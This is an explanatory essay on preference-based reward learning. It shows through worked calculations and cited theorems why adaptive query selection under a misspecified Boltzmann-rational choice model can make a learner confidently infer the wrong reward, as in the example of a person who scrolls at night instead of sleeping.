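# Why adaptive query selection cannot fix a misspecified model of how people choose

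## Learning what a person wants by asking questions

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers what a person wants from their choices. People find it hard to state everything they care about in a form that a machine can pursue, so researchers have the system infer the goal, either by watching what people do or by asking them to choose between options. Asking has an advantage over watching because the system can pick the most informative questions. Both methods need an assumption about how a person's choices depend on what they want.

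Suppose a person decides every evening to be asleep by eleven but stays up scrolling on a phone until one. An assistant on the phone is learning what this person wants, and each night at eleven it offers to dim the screen and silence everything until morning. The person declines on 27 nights out of 30. If the assistant assumes that people mostly choose what they want, it will conclude that this person prefers scrolling to sleep, and it may start lining up more videos. The person would disagree with that conclusion at almost any other time of day.

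### From wants to answers

A *reward* is a numerical score over outcomes that is higher for outcomes a person wants more. The *endorsed reward* matches what the person, on reflection, wants to guide their actions. The scroller's endorsed reward is higher for sleep than for another two hours on the phone. The *planner* is the process, with all its errors and biases, that turns a person's reward into choices. The scroller's planner turns a reward that favours sleep into scrolling. The learner observes only the person's choices, not the reward or the planner.

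Researchers usually give the reward a simple form to keep the problem manageable. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) considers a household robot that picks up plates. The reward for each possible motion is a weighted sum of its features, so learning the reward means learning the weights. A *query* is a choice the learner gives the person, and the learner uses the answer as evidence. In this example, the robot shows two or more motions and the person picks the best.

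The learner also needs a *choice model*, which is its assumed probability of each answer given each possible reward. Any choice model fixes an assumption about the planner, whether or not its designer thinks of it that way. The usual one treats people as *Boltzmann-rational*: they choose better options with higher probability, and their errors are random, with no systematic lean. For a query with two options, A and B, and a reward R, the probability takes a logistic form:

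P(person picks A | R) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [R(A) − R(B)]))

The number β, often called the rationality parameter, controls how reliable the person is. At β = 0 every answer is a coin flip. If A is better than B by one unit of reward, the person picks A about 73% of the time when β = 1, and about 95% of the time when β = 3. Statisticians know the formula as the Bradley-Terry model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe it as a standard assumption when training chatbots on people's comparisons of responses. They also point out that only differences in reward affect the answers, so comparisons can never reveal an absolute level. Adding ten to every score, for example, leaves the predictions unchanged.

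Under the formula, for any positive β, the person picks the option with the higher reward more than half the time. The model allows for frequent mistakes, but not for a person who usually picks the option they value less. If the scroller scrolls on 27 nights out of 30, a learner with this choice model can only raise its estimate of how much they value scrolling.

### Ask, update, ask again

The learner begins with a prior, a spread of belief over the possible rewards, and revises it after each answer by Bayes' rule:

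P(R | answer) ∝ P(answer | R) × P(R)

Each candidate reward becomes more or less credible depending on how probable it made the person's answer. The first factor on the right is the choice model. The revised belief, called the posterior, becomes the prior for the next question.

*Adaptive query selection* means choosing each query in the light of earlier answers, usually to learn as much as possible from the next one. The most common yardstick is *expected information gain*, which Lindley proposed in 1956, according to *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026). Write H for entropy, a measure of how spread out a belief is. The expected information gain of a query Q is the drop in entropy that the learner predicts, averaged over the answers it might receive:

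EIG(Q) = H(R) − E[H(R | answer to Q)]

The same quantity has a second form, which makes its behaviour easier to see:

EIG(Q) = H(answer to Q) − E[H(answer to Q | R)]

Here the first term is how unsure the learner is about what the person will reply. The second is how uncertain the reply would still be if the learner knew the reward, because of the person's own indecision. A good question therefore has an answer that the learner cannot predict and the person can give easily. In Bıyık and colleagues' example of the plates, a robot that only tries to halve the range of possible speeds may ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, which nobody can answer reliably. Such a question has low information gain. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) works out the best question for a learner that is locating a person's ideal item in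 a space of items and has a bell-shaped belief about where it is. The two options sit on either side of the current best guess, along the direction in which the learner is least certain, and a moderate distance apart.

The learner scores the available queries, asks the one with the highest expected gain, updates its belief based on the answer, and repeats. Bıyık and colleagues add a stopping rule, under which the learner stops once no remaining question's expected gain outweighs the burden of asking it, such as the person's time.

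The learner uses the choice model in this loop both to interpret each answer and to forecast which question will be informative. The expected gain from a question is therefore calculated using the learner's own model.

### Why the loop saves questions

When the choice model is right, adaptive selection reduces the number of questions needed. If there are sixteen equally plausible rewards and the person never makes mistakes, a question that splits the candidates evenly between two answers yields one bit of information, the most a two-way choice can yield. Four questions that each halve the remaining candidates identify the right one. A question that separates one candidate from the other fifteen yields only about a third of a bit on average. Randomly drawn questions will include many of that kind, and others whose answers already follow from earlier ones.

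Bıyık and colleagues proved that a learner choosing one question at a time can gather 95% of the information in the best possible sequence of questions by asking about three times as many questions as that sequence contains. The proof assumes a finite set of queries and ignores sampling error. Its guarantee applies to information as the learner's choice model defines it.

*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) describes an early system of this kind, built to learn how people would like a self-driving car to behave. Few people can express this preference as a number or demonstrate it at will, so the system constructed pairs of driving manoeuvres and asked which one the person preferred. It chose each pair to eliminate as large a volume of candidate rewards as possible. In a simulated driving domain, it converged on the desired reward faster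 than methods that did not choose their queries actively. However, Bıyık and colleagues showed that a query with two identical options gets the highest possible score under this volume rule, although the learner gains no information from the answer. In the later experiments of *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), choosing queries by information gain led to faster learning than volume removal in every case.

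A current example is the robot arm in *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), which first learns from demonstrations of tasks such as carrying a mug of coffee past a laptop and a person. Demonstrators cannot attend to everything at once, so the robot infers which features they neglected, discards its conclusions about them, and asks about those features. It assumes Boltzmann-rational answers and picks questions by information gain. In simulation, this method beat standard adaptive questioning by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, averaged over all set-ups, with a largest gap of 30.8%. Both methods choose their questions adaptively, so these figures measure the benefit of the better starting belief, not the advantage over random questions. In a study where 12 people answered ten questions for each of two tasks, the corrected starting belief again helped, as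 did telling people which feature the robot was unsure about.

In that study, the experimenters told participants what the four objectives were, showed them motions that met those objectives, and scored the robot against a reward fixed in advance. This is a sensible way to test whether the robot asks efficient questions, but it leaves out the scroller's situation, because no participant had a goal of their own that they might fail to act on.

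The same loop is now used well outside robotics. In *BED-LLM*, Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) had a language model choose its questions by expected information gain. They report substantial gains over prompting the model to ask good questions, both in 20 Questions and in inferring users' preferences. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) tailor a chatbot's replies to a new user after about ten adaptively chosen comparisons. They attribute their largest reduction in the number of answers needed, up to thirtyfold compared with the standard method, to assuming that each user's reward is a weighted mix of a few shared ones. Adaptive choice then helps to find the weights quickly.

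### Ambiguity, noise and systematic divergence

A learner can be wrong about a person for three quite different reasons, and adaptive questioning does not help equally with all of them.

*Ambiguity* means that the learner has too little data. Suppose someone prefers a slow robot that keeps clear of the furniture to a fast one that brushes past it. This answer could mean that they want the robot to move slowly, to keep clear of the furniture, or both. Adaptive selection is designed to resolve this ambiguity by looking for a query on which the remaining explanations predict different answers, such as a choice between a slow robot that brushes past the furniture and a fast one that keeps clear.

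*Noise* means random error. People misread a question, get tired, or face two options that they like about equally. These errors go in both directions, so they average out over enough answers, though the learner has to ask more questions. Adaptive selection handles noise reasonably well if the learner knows roughly how noisy the person is. In *Vibrotactile Preference Learning*, Zhang, Dao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 people to compare pairs of vibrations from a game controller over 40 rounds and to rate how sure they were of each choice from one to five. Their system gives unsure answers less weight. Other researchers estimate a separate β for each person and direct questions to the more reliable ones. Liu and colleagues note that most of this work still assumes everyone is Boltzmann-rational, only to different degrees.

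Researchers disagree about whether to ask about near-ties. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that near-ties are the pairs most worth asking about, because they aim to predict the winner of every pair and predictions are most likely to fail on near-ties. Bıyık and colleagues would rather spare the person such questions. Either policy can work if the person's errors in answering are random.

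*Systematic divergence* means that the person's choices repeatedly depart from their endorsed reward in the same direction. More answers do not correct this, because no errors in the opposite direction balance it. Adjusting β does not help either. A lower β models the person as less reliable, but the learner still infers that they value the option they pick more often. A Boltzmann-rational choice model therefore treats 27 nights of scrolling as 27 fairly clear answers, and further questions of the same kind will only make the learner more confident in the wrong conclusion.

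A choice model is *misspecified* when it does not describe how the person's choices depend on their endorsed reward. Theoretical work on adaptive questioning often assumes that the model is correct. Zhao and Jun explicitly consider a "realizable" setting, in which some true set of weights generates every answer through the assumed formula. Zhang and colleagues list what they leave out about their users, including changes of context, fatigue, and strategic answers, but the list does not include a gap between what people choose and what they endorse. That gap matters little for their application, vibrations in a game controller, but much more for an assistant that manages someone's evenings, spending, or diet.

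Three familiar conditions produce such a gap. One is akrasia, which is acting against one's own judgement of what is best. For example, someone scrolling at midnight sincerely thinks "I should be asleep" but opens another video.

In addiction, craving and habit can keep a person taking a drug they have sincerely resolved to give up. The pattern may last for years, so observing the person for longer gives a learner more evidence of the same kind.

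A person's desires can also conflict with their wishes about what to desire. A smoker may want a cigarette, which is a first-order desire, and also wish not to want cigarettes, which is a second-order desire. Some philosophers use the higher-order desire to determine what the person really wants, but the choice of a cigarette over no cigarette shows only the desire the smoker acted on.

Asking a better question does not solve the problem by itself. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) observe that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine, and they see it as an advantage of questions that they can ask about that behaviour directly. The assistant could, for instance, ask at six in the evening, when the scroller would choose sleep. But it would then have two sets of answers that contradict each other.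 If its choice model ignores the hour, it will treat the contradiction as noise and conclude that the person values sleep and scrolling about equally. To do better, it needs an assumption about which of the two answers reflects what the person wants, and expected information gain does not supply one.

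## What repeated questioning does under a wrong choice model: a calculation

A small example with invented numbers shows how quickly a learner can become sure of the wrong thing. Each of the scroller's options has a *pleasure* score for what it gives tonight and a *benefit* score for what it gives later. Scrolling has pleasure 3 and benefit 0. Sleep has pleasure 0 and benefit 4, because the person feels better the next day.

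On reflection, the person counts both scores in full. Their endorsed reward is pleasure plus benefit, which comes to 4 for sleep and 3 for scrolling. At eleven at night, however, they give the later benefit only half its weight, so sleep is worth 2 to them and scrolling is still worth 3. Their choice also has some random noise, with β = 1 in the formula for Boltzmann-rational choice:

P(scroll tonight) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(3 − 2))) = 0.73

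This person scrolls on about 22 nights out of 30, so they are a milder case than the one who declined the assistant's offer on 27 nights.

The learner assumes that choices follow pleasure plus *w* times benefit, and its assumed noise level is correct. It starts by giving equal probability to two values of *w*. The first, *w* = 1, is the one the person endorses, and a learner that settles on it will help them get to bed. The second, *w* = 0.5, is the one they act on at night, and a learner that settles on it will conclude that they want to scroll.

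### Ten questions to the wrong answer

Each night the learner asks whether the person would rather scroll or sleep. If *w* = 0.5, the person scrolls with probability 0.73. If *w* = 1, sleep is ahead by one unit, so the probability of scrolling is 0.27. By Bayes' rule, each "scroll" multiplies the odds in favour of *w* = 0.5 by 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7, and each "sleep" divides them by the same number.

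With natural logarithms, we can add the evidence from each answer instead of multiplying it. The unit is the *nat*, about 1.44 bits. Each "scroll" adds exactly 1 nat of evidence for *w* = 0.5, and each "sleep" removes 1 nat. The person scrolls 73% of the time, so an answer adds on average 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46 nats in favour of the wrong value. On average, ten answers add 4.6 nats, which gives odds of about 100 to 1 for the wrong value, and twenty give about 10,000 to 1.

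Those are the odds after a typical run, but individual runs vary. After ten questions, the learner favours *w* = 0.5 about 90% of the time, is back at even odds 7% of the time, and favours the endorsed value the remaining 3%. A better starting belief helps only briefly, since a learner that began at 99 to 1 in favour of *w* = 1 would be back at even odds after about ten answers.

If the person acted on their endorsed reward, they would scroll with probability 0.27, and ten answers would give odds of 100 to 1 in favour of *w* = 1. The learner would reach the same confidence just as quickly, so its confidence does not indicate whether the person acts on their endorsed reward.

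Suppose the learner can also ask a lower-stakes question, where the person chooses between an option with pleasure 1 and an option with benefit 1, such as one more short video or a slightly clearer head tomorrow. The person picks the video with probability 0.62, which is what *w* = 0.5 predicts, while *w* = 1 predicts 0.50. Because these predictions are so close, each answer adds only 0.03 nats on average. The learner would need about 150 such questions to reach the odds produced by asking the high-stakes question ten times.

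The high-stakes question has a much larger expected information gain than the low-stakes one. At the start, the learner considers both replies to the high-stakes question equally likely, an uncertainty of 0.693 nats. If it knew *w*, the noise in the person's choices would still leave 0.582 nats, so the expected gain is 0.111 nats. For the low-stakes question, the uncertainty is 0.686 nats without knowing *w* and 0.678 with it, so the gain is about 0.008. The high-stakes question has the larger expected gain at any odds, so an adaptive learner asks it every time. It reaches the wrong answer about 15 times faster than a learner that asks only the low-stakes question. A learner that chose between the two at random would need about 19 questions to reach odds of 100 to 1, so adaptive selection is roughly twice as fast as random selection.

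The selection rule is working as designed here. Starting from even odds, the high-stakes question reduces the learner's uncertainty by exactly the forecast 0.111 nats, whichever way the person answers. The calculation does not use the person's endorsed reward. Once the odds reach 100 to 1, the expected gain from another question is below 0.005 nats. A learner with a stopping rule like the one Bıyık and colleagues proposed might well stop asking at that point.

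### A wrong reward that fits every answer

In this example, the answers give the learner no evidence that its model is wrong. The value *w* = 0.5 predicts 0.73 for the high-stakes question and 0.62 for the low-stakes one, and these are the person's true probabilities. It also gives the true probability for any other choice between pleasure tonight and benefit later. The model would therefore pass if someone compared predicted with observed frequencies, or held back half the answers and predicted them from the rest.

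If the learner considered every *w* between 0 and 2 instead of only two values, its belief would still concentrate around 0.5.

Statisticians usually call a model misspecified if none of its hypotheses generates the data. Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, use this definition and advise users of adaptive questioning to apply existing tests for misspecification. The scroller's learner would pass these tests, because one of its hypotheses generates the data. Its choice model is wrong only about the endorsed reward, and the answers contain no information about that reward.

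Steinhardt and Evans give a related example in which the model's poor fit eventually becomes apparent. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and a learner observes whether she works or relaxes each day. If she were fully rational, she would do the task on the first day or never. The learner assumes that she is rational apart from random noise, and after six days of delay it is very confident that she does not care about the task. Then she finishes it on the last possible day. The learner can explain the whole sequence only by assuming that her choices are very noisy, so its estimate of how much she cares returns to about where it started. A second learner, which allows for Alice overweighting the present, never becomes confident that she does not care.

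Alice's deadline forces her to do something that contradicts the learner's conclusion. The scroller has no deadline and behaves much the same every night, so the learner sees no such contradiction. Steinhardt and Evans also point out that accurate predictions can reveal little about a person's goals. If someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100, a model that assumes they enjoy boring tasks will predict their actions correctly 99% of the time.

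### Questions asked a week ahead

The learner could also ask about a different night: "Next Tuesday at eleven, would you rather scroll or sleep?" Both the pleasure and the benefit are now delayed, so the person halves both. Scrolling is worth 1.5 and sleep is worth 2, and they pick scrolling with probability 0.38. Most of their answers agree with their endorsed reward, but the majority is smaller than that reward would predict, because halving both scores also halves the gap between them while the noise stays the same.

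Suppose the learner treats a question about next Tuesday the same as one about tonight. Each "scroll" still adds 1 nat in favour of *w* = 0.5, and each "sleep" subtracts 1. On average, an answer to a week-ahead question adds 0.245 nats in favour of *w* = 1.

No value of *w* fits the answers any longer. The person scrolls 73% of the time in one kind of question and 38% in the other, while the learner's model predicts the same percentage for both. The winner depends on the mix. If a fraction *q* of the questions concerns tonight, the evidence balances when

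0.462 × *q* = 0.245 × (1 − *q*)

which gives *q* = 0.35. If more than about 35% of the questions concern tonight, the learner becomes certain that *w* = 0.5. If fewer do, it becomes certain that *w* = 1. The person is the same in both cases, and only the timing of the questions has changed.

If the learner allows any value of *w*, the estimate changes gradually with the mix of questions instead of jumping. It is 0.5 when all the questions concern tonight, about 0.70 when half do, and 0.875 when none do. It never reaches 1, because the learner attributes the smaller gap in the week-ahead answers to a weaker interest in sleep. The model ranks sleep above scrolling only when *w* is above 0.75, and the estimate reaches that value when 35% of the questions concern tonight, the same share as before.

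Unlike the previous case, this one leaves evidence that the learner could find. With an even mix of questions about tonight and next week, the person chooses scrolling in 55% of the pooled answers, which looks like ordinary indecision. If the answers are sorted by timing, 50 of each kind would typically include about 37 "scrolls" for tonight and 19 for next week. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in a thousand. But someone has to suspect that timing matters and record it to make this comparison, and they would still not know which set of answers to believe. A learner whose hypotheses included present bias could fit both percentages, but it would need some assumptions of its own.

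### Where the belief settles

Both cases follow from a general result about Bayesian learning. It uses the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, which measures how badly a set of predicted probabilities matches the real ones. Suppose that a person scrolls with probability *p* and a hypothesis predicts *r*. The divergence is

KL(*p* ‖ *r*) = *p* ln(*p*/*r*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*))

It is zero if the prediction is exactly right and positive otherwise. It equals the average number of nats per answer by which the hypothesis loses to the truth. These are the values for the scroller:

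| Question about | Person scrolls | *w* = 0.5 predicts | *w* = 1 predicts | Divergence for *w* = 0.5 | Divergence for *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tonight | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.462 |
| Next week | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.273 | 0.028 |

When the model is wrong, the learner's belief ends up on the hypotheses with the smallest divergence. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the belief is eventually confined to a particular set of hypotheses, which he called the asymptotic carrier. For a learner that asks several kinds of question, the relevant divergence is an average over the questions asked:

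best-fitting reward = the R that minimises Σ f(Q) × KL(actual answers to Q ‖ answers R predicts)

Here f(Q) is the share of questions of type Q. With an even mix of timings, the average is 0.136 for *w* = 0.5 and 0.245 for *w* = 1, so *w* = 0.5 fits better. If only a fifth of the questions concern tonight, the average is 0.218 for *w* = 0.5 and 0.115 for *w* = 1, so *w* = 1 fits better.

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, sketch why this happens for two hypotheses. The log of the odds is a sum with one term per answer. By the law of large numbers, the average term approaches the difference between the two divergences. If that difference is not zero, the sum grows without limit, so the odds in favour of the hypothesis with the smaller divergence go to infinity. The argument does not require either hypothesis to be true.

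The belief also concentrates quickly. *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) gives a version of Berk's theorem in which the probability left on clearly worse hypotheses shrinks exponentially with the number of answers. The rate is the gap in divergence between those hypotheses and the best one. For the high-stakes question about tonight, the gap is 0.462 nats, which gives the odds of 100 to 1 after ten answers.

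Their survey illustrates the theorem with a fair coin. A learner that considers only the probabilities 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 for heads will become certain of 0.6, the closest to the true value of 0.5. If it considers only 0.25 and 0.75, it never settles, because the two fit equally well. The log-odds wander at random, so the learner is nearly certain of one value for a while, then of the other. The scroller's learner would do the same if the share of its questions about tonight were exactly the balancing share, which is close to 35%.

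A person's answers may not be independent of one another. Someone who scrolled until two last night may be tired enough to choose sleep tonight. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) extends the result to data with complicated dependencies, even where every hypothesis is wrong. The extension restricts the prior and requires each hypothesis's average log-likelihood per observation to converge in the long run. Shalizi compares the process to natural selection, because the hypotheses that predict best end up with nearly all of the learner's belief.

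Making the model more flexible does not by itself remove the problem. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) proved in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* that the belief also concentrates around the points of smallest divergence in models with infinitely many parameters. Extra flexibility helps with the scroller only if it lets the model treat tonight and next week differently. If all the questions concern tonight, a more flexible model will reach the same wrong answer.

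### When the belief chooses the questions

So far, the mix of questions has been fixed in advance. An adaptive learner chooses the mix itself, and its choice can change which reward fits best.

Suppose the learner has a menu of ten questions. One is the high-stakes question about tonight, and the other nine are about nights next week, with slightly lower stakes (pleasure 2.4 against benefit 3.2). A learner that picks at random asks mostly about next week. The answers it gets favour *w* = 1, the endorsed value, by about 0.10 nats each, and it reaches 100 to 1 in favour of that value after about 48 questions. An adaptive learner compares the expected gains, which are 0.111 nats for the question about tonight and 0.074 for each of the others. It therefore asks about tonight every time, and after ten questions it is 100 to 1 in favour of *w* = 0.5.

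Sloman and colleagues call this kind of effect *active learning bias*. Adaptive selection makes the questions unrepresentative, and a wrong model then generalises badly from them. Unrepresentative questions don't cause this problem for a correct model, because the same reward fits best whichever questions are asked. They suggest assuming more noise in the answers as one way to reduce the bias, and this worked in some simulations they report, including one with gambles. It would not correct the learner in the example. If the learner assumed β = 0.5 instead of 1, it would still ask only about tonight, and it would reach the same wrong conclusion in twenty questions instead of ten.

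Expected information gain does not inherently favor questions about tonight. If the questions about next week had higher stakes, the adaptive learner would ask only those and would reach *w* = 1 sooner than a random questioner. If the stakes are equal, the learner's model makes the same predictions for both timings, so it assigns them the same expected gain. The choice between them then depends on something else, such as when the person tends to have the phone in hand.

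Economists have studied this situation because firms and consumers also learn from the results of their own decisions. *Active learning with a misspecified prior* (Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack, 2017) analyses an agent that considers two hypotheses about the payoffs from its actions, both of them false. In one example, two actions look equally informative to the agent, but one moves its belief towards the first hypothesis and the other moves it equally strongly towards the second. Questions about tonight and questions about next week also look equally informative to a learner that ignores timing, and they move its belief in opposite directions, but with unequal strength.

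The long-run outcome depends on how the learner's belief affects what it does next. Suppose an assistant times its questions according to which value of *w* it currently thinks more likely. When it leans towards *w* = 0.5, it asks late in the evening. When it leans towards *w* = 1, it stays silent at night and asks during the day about the coming week. At even odds, it chooses between these schedules at random, with equal probability. Either way, the timing produces answers that support the belief behind it. If the stakes are 3 against 4 throughout, the assistant becomes certain of *w* = 0.5 in about two-thirds of runs and of *w* = 1 in the rest, even though the same person answers every time. The first few answers largely determine which value it settles on.

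Another assistant might check its opinion by asking about the other time. When it leans towards *w* = 0.5 it asks about next week, and when it leans towards *w* = 1 it asks about tonight. The answers then tend to count against whichever value it favours, so it never settles. In the long run, about 35% of its questions concern tonight, the mix at which the evidence favours neither value. It still has spells of false confidence, and about a fifth of the time it holds odds of at least 20 to 1 in favour of *w* = 0.5.

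Fudenberg and colleagues prove that these are the kinds of long-run behaviour to expect in their two-hypothesis model. They call an action attracting if the agent has a positive chance of settling on it and repelling if it has none. Suppose the agent is nearly certain of one hypothesis and acts on it. The agent can settle on that action if the hypothesis it favours fits the resulting data better than the other does, but if the other fits better, the agent's belief drifts away again.

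They also find that beliefs always converge if one hypothesis gives the better explanation whatever the agent does. The learner that asks only about tonight meets an analogous condition, since *w* = 0.5 fits every such question perfectly. Its choice of questions affects only how soon it reaches the wrong answer.

Esponda and Pouzo's earlier paper describes the possible resting points in a more general setting. In what they call a *Berk-Nash equilibrium*, the agent's actions are the best ones given its belief, and its belief is the best fit to the data those actions generate. If behaviour settles down, it settles into such an equilibrium. The assistant whose timing follows its opinion has two of these, one at each value of *w*. The agent in their models usually acts to earn a payoff, whereas a questioner acts to gain information. But Esponda and Pouzo note in their 2026 survey that its results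 also hold for other rules linking beliefs to actions, if those rules meet some continuity conditions.

Later work addresses which resting points an agent can reach. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) shows that the key to predicting such an agent's behaviour is how often it has taken each action. For a questioner, that frequency would be the share of its questions about tonight. *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2021) proves that some equilibria become almost certain outcomes if the agent starts from suitable beliefs. Two copies of the same assistant that start with different priors could therefore draw opposite conclusions about the same person.

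Valuing information more does not necessarily help. The 2017 paper by Fudenberg and colleagues describes a seller who considers two possible demand curves, both wrong. When she charges a high price, the results look more like the curve for which a low price is best, and the reverse happens when she charges a low price. She would learn nothing from charging a middle price. If she is impatient, she eventually settles on that price and stops learning. If she cares enough about future profits, she keeps experimenting and her belief never converges, whereas with a correct model, enough patience would have led her to the best price. The patient seller is closer to a learner that asks questions purely to reduce its uncertainty.

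A learner can swing between opposite convictions without detecting a problem with its model. Fudenberg and colleagues explain that every sequence of results has some probability under the seller's hypotheses, so no sequence contradicts her model outright. Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with one another. To discover that they all fit badly, a learner needs a separate check, such as sorting the answers by timing. This check works only if the learner has asked questions whose answers no single candidate reward can explain.

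## Proofs that questions alone cannot separate goals from errors

A learner could treat the planner, meaning how the scroller chooses, as a second unknown and use the answers to infer both it and the reward. Its hypotheses would then include "wants sleep but gives in at night" as well as "wants to scroll".

In a post on what he calls the easy goal inference problem, Paul Christiano gives the learner unlimited computing power and the person's complete *policy*, a lookup table of what they would do after any sequence of observations, including what they would say in reply to any question. The learner then has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano thinks that even this version remains wide open. If the whole table is not enough to find the endorsed reward, asking questions will not be enough either, because each answer only gives the learner information about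 one entry.

### Every reward fits every policy

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study what a learner can infer about someone whose degree of rationality is unknown. They describe the planner as a function p that takes a reward R and returns a policy. A planner-reward pair (p, R) is *compatible* with the person's policy π if p(R) = π. Like Christiano, they assume the learner knows the policy perfectly, so it can already predict everything the person does.

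Their first theorem is that for every reward R and every policy π, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. The person's behaviour therefore rules out no reward. The scroller's nights on the phone are compatible with wanting sleep, wanting to scroll, or wanting something unrelated, such as to keep bees, because for each of these rewards some planner produces the same behaviour.

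The same gap appears in Bayes' rule. To judge a reward, the learner needs the probability of the observed policy given that reward, which is an average over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p), summed over all planners p

The last factor is the learner's prior belief about planners. Without it, the sum is undefined, and the learner cannot tell whether the behaviour supports one reward over another.

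An assistant that acts on the wrong reward can do a lot of harm. *Regret* is how much less the assistant's policy achieves under the true reward than the best policy would. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which holds that for any policy the assistant follows, there is some reward under which its regret is at least half the worst possible regret.

The half comes from comparing a reward with its negative. Let R be the reward with the largest gap in value between its best and worst policies, and call that gap M. The assistant's regret under R is the best policy's value minus the value of its own policy. Under −R, the best and worst policies trade places, so its regret is the value of its own policy under R minus the worst policy's value. The two regrets add up to M, so at least one of them is M/2 or more.

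Suppose the assistant must support either sleep or scrolling, and one is worth +1 to the person and the other −1. If it commits to one, it risks a regret of 2. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is 1 whichever option is better. Without an assumption about the planner, it cannot lower that worst-case expected regret, however long it observes the person.

### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

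When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann test whether this preference, known as Occam's razor, would lead a learner to a sensible planner and reward. They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something.

They begin with three pairs that fit any policy whatsoever, which they call degenerate:

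- The *indifferent planner* returns the person's policy whatever the reward, and the reward is zero everywhere. On this account, the person wants nothing and just behaves as they do.
- The *greedy planner* picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. The person always wants to do what they are doing.
- The *reversed greedy planner* picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. The person always does what they least want to do.

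These three degenerate pairs are about as simple as an explanation of the policy can be, where simpler means a shorter program. Applying p to R produces the policy in one short step, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. A programmer can build each degenerate pair by adding a few lines to that program, such as a search for the highest score or a minus sign.

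Reversing both the planner and the reward in a sensible explanation also leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats each reward R as p would treat −R. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R), because the two minus signs cancel. The pair (−p, −R) therefore fits the behaviour as well as (p, R) and is almost as short to describe.

Applied to the scroller's choices about tonight, this gives at least six explanations:

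| Planner | Reward | What would serve the person |
|---|---|---|
| Halves later benefits | Pleasure plus benefit | Sleep |
| Makes only random errors | Pleasure plus half the benefit | Scrolling |
| Indifferent | Zero for everything | Nothing in particular |
| Greedy | 1 for whatever they do | Whatever they already do |
| Reversed greedy | −1 for whatever they do | Anything else |
| Reversal of the planner that halves later benefits | Minus pleasure, minus benefit | Scrolling, at −3 against −4 for sleep |

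Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting a program's running time as well as its length does not rule out the indifferent planner or, under an extra assumption, the other two. Limiting only the reward's complexity still allows the indifferent planner, whose reward is zero, and limiting only the planner's complexity still allows the greedy one. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but it would still allow a planner that is indifferent in some situations and greedy in the rest.

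They also argue that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it contains facts about bias that the policy does not determine. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of participants' social security numbers changed how much the participants would pay for goods. A sensible pair would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

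This part of the argument is weaker, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. A messy brain makes the policy complex too, so the argument depends on the sensible pair being longer than the shortest program for the policy. If that program works the way the brain does, and the brain divides neatly into goals and errors, the sensible pair might be as short as any other. Even then, it would be about the same length as its reversal, which recommends the opposite.

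### Why the order of questions cancels out

Armstrong and Mindermann's learner starts with the full policy, so their proof does not involve choosing questions. The following argument extends the result to a learner that chooses each question based on earlier answers.

Two planner-reward pairs, H₁ and H₂, are *observationally equivalent* if, for every available query, they predict the same probability for each answer. Let h be the record of queries and answers so far, and let s(Q | h) be the probability that the learner's selection rule picks query Q next. The rule can be arbitrarily complex. It might maximise expected information gain, make some choices at random, or stop early if "stop" is one of the options.

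At each step, the rule picks a query and the person gives an answer, a. The probability of the whole record under a hypothesis H is therefore a product with two factors per step:

P(record | H) = Π s(Q | h) × P(a | Q, h, H)

To compare the two hypotheses, divide one product by the other. The selection rule uses only the record, so s(Q | h) is the same under both hypotheses and cancels:

P(record | H₁) / P(record | H₂) = Π P(a | Q, h, H₁) / P(a | Q, h, H₂)

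If the pairs are observationally equivalent, every remaining factor is 1, so the whole ratio is 1. By Bayes' rule, the learner ends with the same odds between H₁ and H₂ as it started with.

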